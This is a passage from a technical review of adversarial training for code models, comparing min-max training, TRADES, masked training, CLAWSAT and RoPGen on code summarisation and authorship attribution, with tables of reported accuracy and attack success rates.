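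Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, tested two values of this weight on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18, a common image network with 11 million parameters, for 200 epochs. They mention no pre-trained weights, so the runs probably started from random ones. The table gives accuracy (%) under attacks of increasing size.

| Training method | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
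|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Min-max at ε = 8/255 | 84.1 | 75.8 | 43.1 |
| Min-max at ε = 2/255 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 28.7 |
| TRADES, weight 2 | 81.9 | 73.5 | 41.5 |
| TRADES, weight 0.2 | 91.5 | 27.6 | 3.3 |

Lowering the TRADES weight from 2 to 0.2 raised clean accuracy by almost 10 points but removed nearly all robustness at the largest budget. Min-max training with a smaller budget reached about the same clean accuracy and kept far more robustness, so in this experiment reducing the training budget was a much better way to recover clean accuracy than reducing the TRADES weight. Two weights are too few to show the whole trade-off, and a value between them might do better. TRADES with a weight of 2 was also worse than min-max training at 8/255 in both clean accuracy and robustness. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a larger network, however, TRADES was the more robust of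 the two under AutoAttack.

### Min-max training

Min-max training replaces the fixed set with a search that continues throughout training. Its objective is

minimise over θ: Σ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where θ stands for the model's weights, δ for an allowed change to the input, and the sum runs over the training examples. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, describe this as training on the worst perturbation of each example instead of on the example itself. For code, the developer has to supply two things, a set of changes that leave the correct answer the same and an efficient way to search it.

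For images, the standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the clean image and repeats one update K times:

x′ₖ₊₁ = Π( x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x′ₖ), y)) )

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value that is more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value. For instance, if a pixel value starts at 100, ε is 8 and α is 3, three steps in the same direction give 103, 106 and 109, and the projection reduces 109 to 108. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack moves in the direction that increases the loss. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses ten steps of a variant called APGD, which adjusts the step size automatically, and estimates that the search makes fine-tuning take about ten times as much computation.

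Attacks and training use the same kind of gradient. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) describes the attack on a code model as holding the weights constant and following the gradient to change the program. Training instead changes the weights while the program stays constant. Min-max training alternates between these two steps, and each weight update treats the altered programs as ordinary training examples.

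The worst change, δ*, depends on the weights, but Danskin's theorem states that the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights is the gradient of the loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. With a finite set of edits, if one edit is strictly the worst, it remains the worst after a small enough change to the weights, so the others can be ignored for that step. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* reports that Gao and colleagues confirmed that the theorem also holds for the discrete changes possible in code. But the theorem applies only to the true worst change, and if the search misses it, the model is trained on an easier problem.

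How close a search can get to the program with the highest loss depends on the permitted edits. According to Chen and colleagues, Gao and colleagues' own defence, EverI, collects every program that the permitted transformations can produce from the original and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is possible only if there are few enough programs to enumerate. Otherwise, the developer needs an approximate search like that of Ramakrishnan and colleagues.

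A numerical example shows why repeating the search can matter. Suppose an attacker can rename variables, insert dead code or turn a for loop into a while loop, and that these edits lower Ana's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85 respectively. Min-max training uses the renamed program, which has the highest loss. The other two programs are perturbed but not adversarial, because the model still chooses Ana. After some training, her probability might be 0.8 with the variables renamed but 0.55 with dead code inserted. A fixed set would still contain only the renamed program, whose loss has fallen to 0.223. A new search would find the program with dead code, whose loss is 0.598. The model still chooses Ana for this program, so it is not an adversarial example, but it is now the most useful one to train on.

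Developers can also repeat the search less often than at every step. Ramakrishnan and colleagues regenerated the altered programs every epoch for a plain sequence model and every two epochs for code2seq. For each batch, they used the most damaging transformation. Their method is min-max training with a composite loss because it adds a clean term to the worst-case term. They set the weight λ between them to 0.4. TRADES, as image researchers normally use it, belongs in the same category, but it runs a new PGD search at every step.

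Either min-max method can start from a pre-trained model instead of random weights. This helps the search as well as the model, because the first attacks then have meaningful predictions to overturn. With random weights, the early searches require a lot of computation and may find little that is useful for training. The developer could also train on clean data for the first few epochs and then switch to min-max training, which is effectively same-task pre-training. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* lists lower clean accuracy and heavy computation as side effects of min-max training but not of the methods with a fixed set. The heavy computation comes from repeating the search. The difference in clean accuracy is less certain, because it also depends on how many clean examples each method includes.

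### Results on code2seq and Abuhamad's network

Li and colleagues' four research questions concern how the developer obtains the altered programs, how the loss treats them, which kinds of program go into training, and which model training starts from. This account relies on Chen and colleagues' summary, which describes the findings without giving scores, attacks, metrics or datasets. It shows which method did better but not by how much, and a difference may be no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

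*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* describes the examples in Li and colleagues' study as coming from a white-box gradient attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. This may be right, but it needs a better source. The same sentence attributes this kind of attack to a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, which the survey elsewhere lists among black-box attacks. Chen and colleagues also class Zhang and colleagues' attack as black-box.

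Li and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining altered programs: altering the inputs without looking for the worst case, and choosing the altered versions with the highest loss. Which worked better depended on the task. This is plausible because the two networks represent code differently. Renaming a variable changes the end of some code2seq paths, but it affects the input to Abuhamad's network only if the old or new name is among the roughly 2,500 terms in that input. The performance of the min-max methods also depended on how many times the developer regenerated the altered programs, so Li and colleagues suggested that a developer can accept longer training in exchange for more robustness.

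Composite loss was generally more effective than ordinary loss. In studies of code models, effectiveness usually means performance on clean inputs. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* supports this reading, since it cites the same study for the claim that a composite loss can keep clean accuracy high while improving robustness. For robustness, the better loss depended on the rest of the method. Chen and colleagues write that composite loss was more robust with "object-oriented methods", while ordinary loss was more robust with methods similar to data augmentation.

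"Object-oriented" is almost certainly a mistake, since the term normally describes a style of programming, not how a loss treats its examples. In the same passage, Chen and colleagues refer to "optimization objective based methods" that use the min-max strategy, which are the natural counterpart to data augmentation. If they meant these methods, min-max training with a composite loss was more robust than min-max training alone, while mixing directly was more robust than a composite loss on a fixed set.

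The clean term may improve robustness, even though it leaves less weight on the adversarial term, by helping a network that starts from random weights learn the task. A model cannot correctly summarise an altered program if it has not learned to summarise programs at all, and pure min-max training includes the clean version of a program only when no allowed change gives a higher loss. If so, the clean term should matter less for robustness when the network has already learned the task from clean data. Chen and colleagues' summary gives no result for adding a clean term to the adversarial training of such a network.

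The second half is harder to explain, because mixing directly and using a simple composite loss can be nearly the same calculation. The difference may come from the weights on the two terms or from the composite losses that Li and colleagues chose. Without the formulas and scores, it would be unwise to conclude that separate loss terms in themselves make a model less robust.

The third question is which programs to train on. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples, rather than merely perturbed programs, were the key to robustness. This fits Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack results. If random renaming does not harm code2seq, training on randomly renamed programs would probably teach it little about the names that do fool it. Li and colleagues also found that robustness was closely related to the types of transformation used to make the adversarial examples, and they recommended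 including many types so that training covers more of the changes an attacker might make.

This also affects comparisons between pre-trained models and models trained from scratch. If one model trains on programs that fool it and the other on programs that fooled an earlier model, the second may get more programs that are merely perturbed and fewer that are adversarial for it. A difference in robustness could then come from the training data rather than the starting point, even if both training sets are the same size and contain the same transformations.

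### The effect of a pre-trained start

The fourth question concerns adversarial training from a pre-trained model, which saved time and produced models roughly as robust as those trained by mixing directly. The pre-trained models could also be more robust than those trained with composite-loss methods. The comparison with mixing directly is more informative because both methods normally use an ordinary loss on clean and adversarial programs, and differ mainly in whether training continues from the clean model or starts from scratch. The pre-trained start therefore seems to have saved time without making the final model more robust.

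The advantage of adversarial fine-tuning over composite loss may not come from pre-training. Adversarial fine-tuning normally uses ordinary loss, which Li and colleagues had already found to be more robust than composite loss among methods with a fixed set. That difference alone could explain the advantage. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, an experimenter would have to use the same composite loss from both starting points. It is also unclear whether "composite loss methods" in Chen and colleagues' summary includes the min-max version.

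The models stopped improving after a few epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, whereas longer min-max training can increase robustness. This may be because adversarial fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, so further passes add little once the model handles them, while min-max training keeps searching for new examples that fool the current model. If this explanation is right, attacking the fine-tuned model again to generate new examples should help more than continuing with the old ones.

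In their summary, Chen and colleagues report on training time and robustness but not on how the pre-trained start affected clean performance. They say only that extra epochs did not lead to better "model performance". The summary therefore does not show whether starting from a pre-trained model reduces the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Equal robustness in less time would be a clear gain if clean performance were also equal, but a less attractive one if it were lower.

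If Li and colleagues timed only fine-tuning, the pre-trained model would almost inevitably have a shorter training time, because most of its training was already done.

### What "pre-trained" means in the study

The pre-training was almost certainly on the same task. The best evidence is Yin and colleagues' description of adversarial fine-tuning, which cites Li and colleagues and uses the same original training set for both the clean training and the fine-tuning. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* also defines adversarial fine-tuning as starting from a model "pretrained on the normal training dataset". The choice of networks fits this reading too, since neither normally has general pre-training.

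This evidence doesn't quite prove what Li and colleagues did in every run. They could, for example, have pre-trained code2seq on a larger collection of Java methods and then moved to a smaller one. But nothing in Chen and colleagues' summary suggests a second dataset, and the simpler reading explains all the reported findings.

It would also explain why the pre-trained models were no more robust than those trained on a direct mixture. Same-task pre-training adds no new programs and only changes the order in which the model sees the data. It can still save time, because the model does not have to learn the task again while it learns to resist attacks.

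The same reading helps explain why few epochs were needed here, while Ngnawé and colleagues saw slow progress in image classifiers. Their networks had not been trained on the target task, whereas a code2seq model with same-task pre-training already names methods well when adversarial training begins. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks, data and attacks also differ.

These findings are of limited help for CodeBERT and similar models, because Li and colleagues apparently pre-trained their models only on data from the task itself.

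Their result is more relevant to a choice that comes after general pre-training. A developer can fine-tune CodeBERT on clean and adversarial programs together from the start, or fine-tune it on clean programs first and add the adversarial ones later. The second option resembles the adversarial fine-tuning in Li and colleagues' study, so the two options might give about the same robustness. The second would probably save less time than it did for code2seq, since fine-tuning a model like CodeBERT is already short. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026), for instance, reports fine-tuning on original and adversarial code for only 2, 5 or 10 epochs, depending on the task, with no noticeable drop in performance on clean data.

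An experiment could separate the effects of the two kinds of pre-training by training one CodeBERT-sized architecture in four ways. Two models would start from random weights and two from CodeBERT's published weights. Within each pair, one model would train on a mixture of clean and adversarial programs from the start, and the other would train on clean programs first. The difference between the pairs would show the effect of general pre-training, and the difference within each pair would show the effect of same-task pre-training. Li and colleagues' comparison covers, at most, the pair that starts from random weights.

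## Code summarisation

The correct summary of a program can depend on the names in it. Zhou and colleagues' study of comment generation includes a function called `avg_velocity` that divides `distance` by `time`. If an attacker renames the function `density` and its inputs `mass` and `volume`, the computation stays the same, but a good summary would now be about density. Zhou and colleagues therefore do not count the renamed function as an adversarial example. A model that ignored names could describe either version only as dividing two numbers. Defence may therefore reduce accuracy on this task, because training a model to ignore misleading names may also make it ignore helpful ones.

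Large language models rely on names too. Zeng, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning*, tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 2,000 Python functions. Replacing variable names and other identifiers with labels such as `var_1` lowered the similarity between the models' summaries and the reference summaries by 9 to 12 points out of 100. Replacing only the function's name, or inserting dead code, lowered it by 3 to 5. In an example from *When Names Disappear* (2025), a model explains the purpose of a program when the names are present and describes it line by line when they are not. Misleading names can be worse than missing ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated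 programs and found that models often described what the new names suggested. Neither changes to the prompt nor fine-tuning removed the problem.

Small models that predict method names may lose only a little accuracy when trained without variable names. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on Python code in which placeholders replaced all variable and parameter names. Its clean F1 was 30.9, compared with 33.7 for a model trained on the real names. The placeholder model was no harder to fool, perhaps because the attacker could still rename fields and insert new statements.

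### Adversarial training from random weights

Ramakrishnan and colleagues edit the programs once, before training, to produce "sketches", which are programs with holes that the gradient search fills with words. To rename a parameter, for example, they put the same hole everywhere the parameter occurs, and the search averages the gradient over these places before it picks one word. They repeat the search during training, so the words can change as the model learns. In the composite loss, the clean term has a weight of 0.4 and the adversarial term 0.6.

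Two kinds of model were trained from random weights, code2seq and seq2seq, a plain sequence model that reads the program as a list of tokens. Each training set had 150,000 methods. The table gives F1 on clean test programs and under a gradient attack limited to one edit.

| Model and dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
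|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java (code2seq data) | 37.8 | 40.7 | 23.3 | 32.0 |
| seq2seq, Java (CodeSearchNet) | 32.3 | 37.8 | 17.2 | 32.8 |
| seq2seq, Python (CodeSearchNet) | 28.9 | 36.2 | 16.2 | 32.2 |
| seq2seq, Python (Py150) | 34.3 | 41.8 | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| code2seq, Java (code2seq data) | 41.4 | 43.6 | 24.6 | 31.6 |
| code2seq, Java (CodeSearchNet) | 39.2 | 40.6 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| code2seq, Python (CodeSearchNet) | 37.4 | 37.3 | 21.0 | 23.8 |
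| code2seq, Python (Py150) | 39.7 | 40.2 | 23.7 | 29.5 |

Adversarial training raised the score under attack in all eight cases and the clean score in seven. In the eighth, the clean score fell by only 0.1. So the expected trade-off between robustness and accuracy did not appear, even without pre-training.

The clean gain does not seem to come from the adversarial words. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues filled the holes at random but still trained on the most damaging of the eight transformations, seq2seq's clean scores were within 0.7 points of those in the table. Data augmentation with one random transformation per program changed the two models' clean scores by −0.6 to +1.0 points. The benefit may come from seeing each program in several difficult forms, which would be especially useful when training data is limited, as it was in the image experiments where Tsipras and colleagues found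 that adversarial training raised clean accuracy. The gradient search did improve robustness, raising seq2seq's attacked scores by 2.4 to 4.5 points over random filling.

Adversarial training also helped against longer attacks than those used in training. Under five transformations in a row, seq2seq on the CodeSearchNet Java data scored 9.8 after ordinary training and 29.7 after adversarial training. But that attack tried only ten of the 32,768 possible sequences of transformations for each program. Trying 50 lowered the adversarially trained model's score to 27.4, so its worst-case score is probably lower still.

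code2seq gained less robustness than seq2seq on every dataset. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that this is because a single edit can change many of the syntax-tree paths that code2seq receives.

### A stronger attack

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack searches for the most harmful word but leaves the place where it goes largely to chance. Srikant and colleagues search for both. They give every place in the program a switch z, which is 1 if the attacker changes that place and 0 otherwise, and a replacement word u. If P is the original program, the altered one is

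P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

with at most k switches on. To use gradients, they let the switches and word choices take fractional values during the search, then sample a real edit from the result. The search alternates between improving the places and improving the words. Because the loss changes abruptly from one choice to the next, they also average it over ten slightly shifted copies of the word choices, a technique called randomised smoothing.

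The attack was tested on a seq2seq model, using only Python methods that the model had named perfectly. With one change allowed, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack made 19.9% of the words in the predicted names wrong. Also choosing where to make the change raised this to 23.2%, and smoothing raised it to 30.3%. With five changes, the original attack reached 37.5% and the full method 51.7%. Using random words in random places had no effect.

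The new, stronger attack was also more useful for training. Min-max training with the older attack reduced the new attack's success rate from 30.3% to 19.1%, and training with the new attack reduced it to 13.8%. For the defended models, Srikant and colleagues reported only attack success rates, which exclude words that a model already gets wrong on clean code, so the results don't show how the training affected F1 on clean code.

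### Hiding names at random

Zhou and colleagues' models generate whole comments instead of method names. BLEU scores each comment by how many short word sequences it shares with the reference. Their attack, ACCENT, looks up the five names closest in meaning to each identifier and keeps the one that lowers BLEU most. It then replaces the two or three identifiers that seem to matter most. Using only similar names is meant to rule out changes like the one from velocity to density.

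Their defence, masked training, replaces randomly chosen identifiers with a symbol for an unknown word, so the model trains on perturbed examples rather than adversarial ones found by search. The loss has one term for the original program and one for the masked version. The table compares masked training with mixing adversarial examples directly into the training data, for Java and an attack that changes at most two identifiers. Each cell gives clean BLEU, then BLEU under attack.

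| Model | Ordinary training | Mixing directly | Masked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 35.5 / 13.1 | 38.1 / 22.6 | 39.6 / 31.9 |
| Transformer | 44.6 / 13.2 | 34.1 / 18.1 | 44.8 / 40.1 |
| Graph network | 39.4 / 16.4 | 34.3 / 17.3 | 36.6 / 19.6 |
| CSCG (trained to summarise and to write code) | 42.4 / 8.9 | 35.4 / 15.9 | 35.4 / 18.4 |
| Rencos (also retrieves similar code) | 44.0 / 40.7 | 41.5 / 40.3 | 43.7 / 43.5 |

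The same defence lowered clean scores by widely different amounts across architectures. Masked training left the transformer's clean score almost unchanged and tripled its score under attack, but it lowered CSCG's clean BLEU by 7 points. On Python, no model lost more than 1.7 points from masked training. Mixing directly was riskier and reduced Rencos's clean score on Python from 33.3 to 15.6.

Masked training's success seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples matter more for robustness than perturbed ones. One possible reason is that hiding names at random makes a model less dependent on any particular name, while a fixed set of adversarial examples covers only the replacements it contains. The test may also have been too easy, because Zhou and colleagues' description suggests that they made the adversarial test programs by attacking the ordinary models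 and then reused them on the defended ones, as Yin and colleagues did with CodeGPTSensor+.

### Pre-training on altered programs

General pre-training does not always help with summarisation, even on clean code. In *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020), Jain, Jain and colleagues pre-trained small transformers on 1.8 million JavaScript methods, then fine-tuned them on about 81,000 labelled examples to name methods. Pre-training by filling in hidden words gave an F1 of 12.5, compared with 16.9 for the same architecture trained from random weights. Their own method, ContraCode, gave 17.2.

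ContraCode uses contrastive learning. Compiler tools make several versions of each method with edits such as renaming variables and removing dead code, and the network learns to pick out two versions of the same method from a large set of others. This needs no labels. When Jain and colleagues instead applied such edits to the labelled data while training from scratch, F1 fell from 16.9 to 15.7. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found the opposite, but they used different edits, and one of Jain and colleagues' edits drops lines, which can change what a program does. Jain and colleagues tested robustness only on recognising whether two programs solve the same problem, and ContraCode helped greatly there.

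ContraCode's altered programs are random. Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, added adversarial ones, which makes their method, CLAW, a form of robust pre-training. For each program P, they make a random variant P₁ and an adversarial variant P₂, and train the network to minimise

C(P, P₁) + C(P₁, P₂)

where C is a contrastive loss. It is low when the network represents the two versions similarly to each other and differently from the other programs in the batch. The attacker chooses P₂ to make C(P, P₂) as high as possible, so the attack needs no correct summary, only a representation to disturb.

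Suppose a program's similarity to its variant is 0.9 and its similarity to each of two unrelated programs is 0.1. If every similarity is divided by a temperature of 0.5, the network gives the right match a probability of e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + 2e^0.2), or 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If an adversarial renaming lowers the first similarity to 0.3, the probability falls to 0.43 and the loss rises to 0.85. Training reduces this loss by making the network's representation depend less on the name that the attacker changed.

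Jia and colleagues pre-trained on about 500,000 Python methods and 600,000 Java methods from CodeSearchNet. To measure the effect of pre-training alone, they froze the pre-trained weights and trained only the part of the model that produces the summary. The table gives F1 scores.

| Pre-training, weights frozen | Python, clean | Python, attacked | Java, clean | Java, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
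| ContraCode | 25.5 | 15.5 | 20.9 | 16.6 |
| CLAW | 25.5 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

Adversarial variants therefore made the Python representation more robust without lowering its clean score. On Java they mainly raised the clean score. But all these scores are far below those of models with all their weights fine-tuned, so a developer would usually fine-tune them all. After ordinary fine-tuning of this kind, CLAW's lead over ContraCode in F1 under attack on Python shrank from 3.6 points to 1.0.

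### The staggered schedule

The second half of CLAWSAT is a fine-tuning method called staggered adversarial training. In each epoch, the model first trains on all the clean batches. It then goes through the batches again, training on programs altered to attack the current model. A setting τ determines how often this second pass happens. Jia and colleagues tried intervals of up to ten epochs, and a second pass in every epoch worked best. Their standard adversarial training generates new attacks for every batch.

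The next table compares the methods with no weights frozen. The model is a recurrent network, and the attack makes one change at a random place, using the gradient to choose the word.

| Starting weights | Training on the task | Python, clean | Python, attacked | Java, clean | Java, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 33.3 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 29.9 |
| Random | Adversarial, every batch | 33.0 | 32.2 | 37.8 | 34.9 |
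| ContraCode | Ordinary | 36.3 | 29.0 | 41.4 | 33.0 |
| ContraCode | Staggered | 41.0 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 38.1 |
| CLAW | Ordinary | 36.6 | 30.0 | 41.2 | 33.5 |
| CLAW | Adversarial, every batch | 33.0 | 32.7 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| CLAW | Staggered (CLAWSAT) | 42.1 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 38.8 |

When every batch contained attacks, adversarial training gave a better attacked score than ordinary training but a worse clean score. The drop in clean score was larger when training started from a pre-trained model. On Python, the clean score fell by 0.3 points for the randomly initialised model and 3.6 points for the CLAW model, leaving the two with the same clean score. Adversarial training thus removed nearly all of the roughly three-point gain from pre-training. On Java, the CLAW model's clean score also fell more, but the model stayed about a point ahead on both clean and attacked scores.

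This pattern may be specific to recurrent networks. When Jia and colleagues repeated the Python experiment with a transformer, adversarial training lowered the score on clean code by 1.4 points when it started from random weights and by 1.1 when it started from CLAW, and the pre-trained model still scored three points higher there.

Jia and colleagues argue that including attacks in every batch overwrites what the model learned in pre-training. The distances between the pre-trained and final weights are consistent with this, at 208 after ordinary fine-tuning, 233 with the staggered schedule and 323 after standard adversarial training. But preserving the pre-trained weights cannot fully explain why the staggered schedule worked, because ordinary fine-tuning changed them less and its clean Python score was 5.6 points lower.

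### Whether both scores can rise together

Jia and colleagues argue that a developer need not give up accuracy for robustness. Their main baseline is ContraCode with ordinary fine-tuning, which adds no defence against attacks. On Python, CLAWSAT scored 5.8 points higher than this baseline on clean F1 and 11.7 points higher on attacked F1. (The paper's text gives larger gains, of nearly 8% and 14.7%, which do not match its table.) On Java, the gains were 0.4 and 5.8 points. The clean gain is small, though larger than the standard deviation of either model's score over five runs (0.27 and 0.14). The claim is well supported for Python, but on Java the benefit is mainly robustness.

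Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. When ContraCode also used the staggered schedule, CLAWSAT's lead fell to about one point on each Python measure and less on Java. The choice of transformations also mattered more in fine-tuning than in pre-training. Fine-tuning only on inserted statements, instead of all the transformations, lowered CLAWSAT's Python score under attack by more than 5 points, while changing the transformations used in pre-training made less than a point of difference. With the transformer, the staggered schedule again raised both scores, but by only 1.0 and 3.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning from CLAW.

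The test attack was also fairly weak. It was the same kind used in training, and it did not choose where to change the code or use smoothing, although Srikant and colleagues had already shown that these raise the success rate by about half. Allowing five changes instead of one lowered CLAWSAT's score under attack only from 40.7 to 38.1, but those changes were also made at random places.

The comparison lacks a model that starts from random weights and trains on the staggered schedule, so it cannot show that pre-training is necessary for both scores to rise. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' seq2seq model is close to the missing one. It started from random weights, trained on clean and altered programs together, and received new attacks once per epoch. On Py150, which Jia and colleagues also used for fine-tuning, its clean F1 rose from 34.3 to 41.8, almost the same as CLAWSAT's 42.1. The two studies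 used different samples and attacks, so the 0.3-point difference does not measure what pre-training adds, but most of the gain in clean F1 seems to be available without pre-training.

Extra training could also explain part of the gain. Each epoch of the staggered schedule passes through the data twice, so ten epochs contain about twice as many weight updates as ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues say that ten epochs were enough in practice for all their methods, but twenty epochs of ordinary fine-tuning would have shown whether the extra updates mattered.

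For larger models with general pre-training, some evidence suggests that removing names during fine-tuning can improve both robustness and accuracy. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder on original code, then on code without the function's name, then on code without its other identifiers, and combined the three stages in each training step. They report better summaries of both the original and the obfuscated code. However, their changes to the programs were not adversarial, and replacing a name with `var_1` is a milder test than replacing it with a word chosen to mislead the model.

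## Code authorship attribution

Attribution depends on coding style, so an edit that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged can still remove the evidence of who wrote it, or make the code resemble another programmer's.

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) derives a theoretical limit on how accurate a robust classifier can be. Suppose two programs are connected if the attacker can turn one into the other. A robust classifier must name the same author for every program in a connected group. If Ana and Ben each wrote half of the programs in a group, no robust classifier can be right about more than half of them. Allowing the attacker another kind of edit can merge groups but never split them, so the best possible accuracy stays the same or falls.

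Robustness in code authorship attribution always means robustness to a particular list of edits, because no classifier could be both accurate and robust to every edit that preserves a program's behaviour. A common test set contains C++ programs by 204 people who each solved the same eight problems in the Google Code Jam contest. All correct solutions to a problem do the same thing, so an attacker who could make any behaviour-preserving edit could turn one person's solution into any other's. A classifier robust to all such edits would have to attribute all 204 solutions to the same person, and would be right about only one of them.

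### Hiding an author and imitating another

A programmer may want to stay anonymous or to put the blame on somebody else. Suppose Ana writes a program, and a classifier assigns a probability of 0.7 to Ana being the author, 0.2 to Ben and 0.1 to Carl. Ana edits the program, and the probabilities become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The classifier now attributes the program to Carl, so Ana has succeeded if she only wanted to hide, but failed if she wanted to imitate Ben.

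A hiding attack succeeds if the classifier attributes the code to anyone other than its true author, while an imitation attack succeeds only if the classifier attributes it to a chosen victim. An imitation attack can therefore fail even when the classifier names the wrong author, so a low success rate for imitation does not show that the classifier still identifies the true one.

*RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) automated both attacks. Its tool measures up to 23 coding habits, such as how names are formed, where variables are declared and how deeply loops are nested. It imitates Ben by comparing Ana's program with samples of his code and rewriting the features that differ. It hides Ana by imitating another author whose style requires changing many lines. The tool rewrites a program in about 1.5 seconds without querying the classifier. An older attack by Quiring and colleagues queries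 the classifier during a Monte-Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of edits and explores further from the most promising ones. It took about 40 minutes per program in one test.

### Training on borrowed styles

Li, Chen and colleagues built the RoPGen defence from the same rewriting tool. Its data augmentation rewrites training programs in the styles of other authors but keeps the original labels. A program by Ana rewritten in Ben's style is still labelled as Ana's, so the network learns not to rely on habits that the tool can copy. RoPGen also makes smaller changes to programs, either by repeating edits that fooled an ordinary model or by altering one habit at a time. Many of the resulting programs are perturbed rather than adversarial.

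The other part, gradient augmentation, determines which parts of the network learn from which programs. The loss is

L(full network; original and imitating programs) + Σⱼ L(sub-network j; slightly changed programs)

Each sub-network consists of the first nodes in every layer, for example the first 80%, and shares its weights with the full network. Each sub-network has to identify the author on its own, which is meant to stop the full network from relying on a narrow set of features. Li, Chen and colleagues used three sub-networks for Abuhamad's network on the contest C++ data.

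They also tested PbNN, the path-based network that Dipongkor and colleagues later used as a baseline. Neither network has general pre-training. The data came from the C++ contest set (1,632 files), 2,396 Java contest files by 74 authors, 2,072 C files from GitHub by 67 authors, and 2,827 Java files from GitHub by 40 authors. Each table cell gives the percentage after ordinary training, then after RoPGen. Both attacks are the fast rewriting kind.

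| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Imitation success | Hiding success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuhamad's network, contest C++ | 88.2 / 92.1 | 43.9 / 3.4 | 94.8 / 15.0 |
| Abuhamad's network, GitHub C | 79.9 / 84.9 | 24.3 / 1.3 | 75.0 / 12.4 |
| Abuhamad's network, contest Java | 98.5 / 98.5 | 17.7 / 0.7 | 66.3 / 10.9 |
| Abuhamad's network, GitHub Java | 88.4 / 90.0 | 45.1 / 0.3 | 45.0 / 4.2 |
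| PbNN, contest C++ | 84.8 / 67.6 | 36.8 / 6.3 | 95.0 / 35.0 |
| PbNN, GitHub C | 76.7 / 79.7 | 18.4 / 7.2 | 42.7 / 11.6 |
| PbNN, contest Java | 86.2 / 83.6 | 21.0 / 0.6 | 60.3 / 25.0 |
| PbNN, GitHub Java | 95.4 / 86.1 | 74.6 / 18.0 | 64.5 / 25.7 |

With the tree-search results included, RoPGen reduced the average success rate of imitation attacks by 22.8 percentage points, from about 28% to 6%, and of hiding attacks by 41.0 points, from about 65% to 24%.

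The effect on clean accuracy depended on the network. Abuhamad's network gained 2.6 points on average and PbNN lost 6.5, although both received the same defence on the same data. PbNN's worst loss was 17.2 points, on the contest C++ programs. Even there, the exchange bought a good deal of robustness. Robust accuracy against hiding works out at roughly 44%, up from 4%. (This is approximate, because the attacked programs came from only 20 of the authors.)

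The average reductions combine an easy test with a harder one. The easy test is the rewriting attack, which makes the same kinds of edits as RoPGen's training data and does not look for weaknesses in the classifier. Its average success rate at hiding the author fell from 68% to 17%. The average success rate of tree search limited to three edits fell only from 60% to 38%, and on the contest C++ programs tree search still hid the author about 60% of the time.

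Any successful imitation also hides the true author, and imitation was more effective than the attack designed only to hide the author. Against an ordinary PbNN on GitHub Java, imitation succeeded 74.6% of the time and the hiding attack 64.5%. The two rates have slightly different denominators, but the more likely reason for the gap is that the hiding attack often chose an author poorly suited to imitation.

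Li, Chen and colleagues also compared RoPGen with simpler methods, using Abuhamad's network and the contest C++ data.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Hiding success, rewriting (%) | Hiding success, tree search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2 | 94.8 | 87.7 |
| Mixing in tree-search programs | 92.6 | 100.0 | 61.4 |
| Mixing in tree-search and imitating programs | 89.2 | 15.8 | 63.5 |
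| Min-max, changing one habit at a time | 86.2 | 94.2 | 81.7 |
| RoPGen | 92.1 | 15.0 | 58.3 |

Adding tree-search programs raised clean accuracy but left the network with no defence against rewriting. Adding imitating programs removed most of that weakness. The sub-networks mattered much less here. Without them, and with all of RoPGen's programs in one ordinary loss, hiding the author succeeded 15.4% of the time by rewriting and 62.7% by tree search. On the GitHub C programs, however, rewriting succeeded 12.4% of the time against RoPGen and 27.9% against the plain mixture, so the sub-networks or the slightly changed programs may be more useful there.

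Min-max training probably did poorly because its search was weak. Finding the worst combination of edits would have taken too long, so this version changed only one habit at a time. RoPGen was also slow, increasing PbNN's training time on the contest C++ data from about one minute to 98 minutes.

### Removing style before classification

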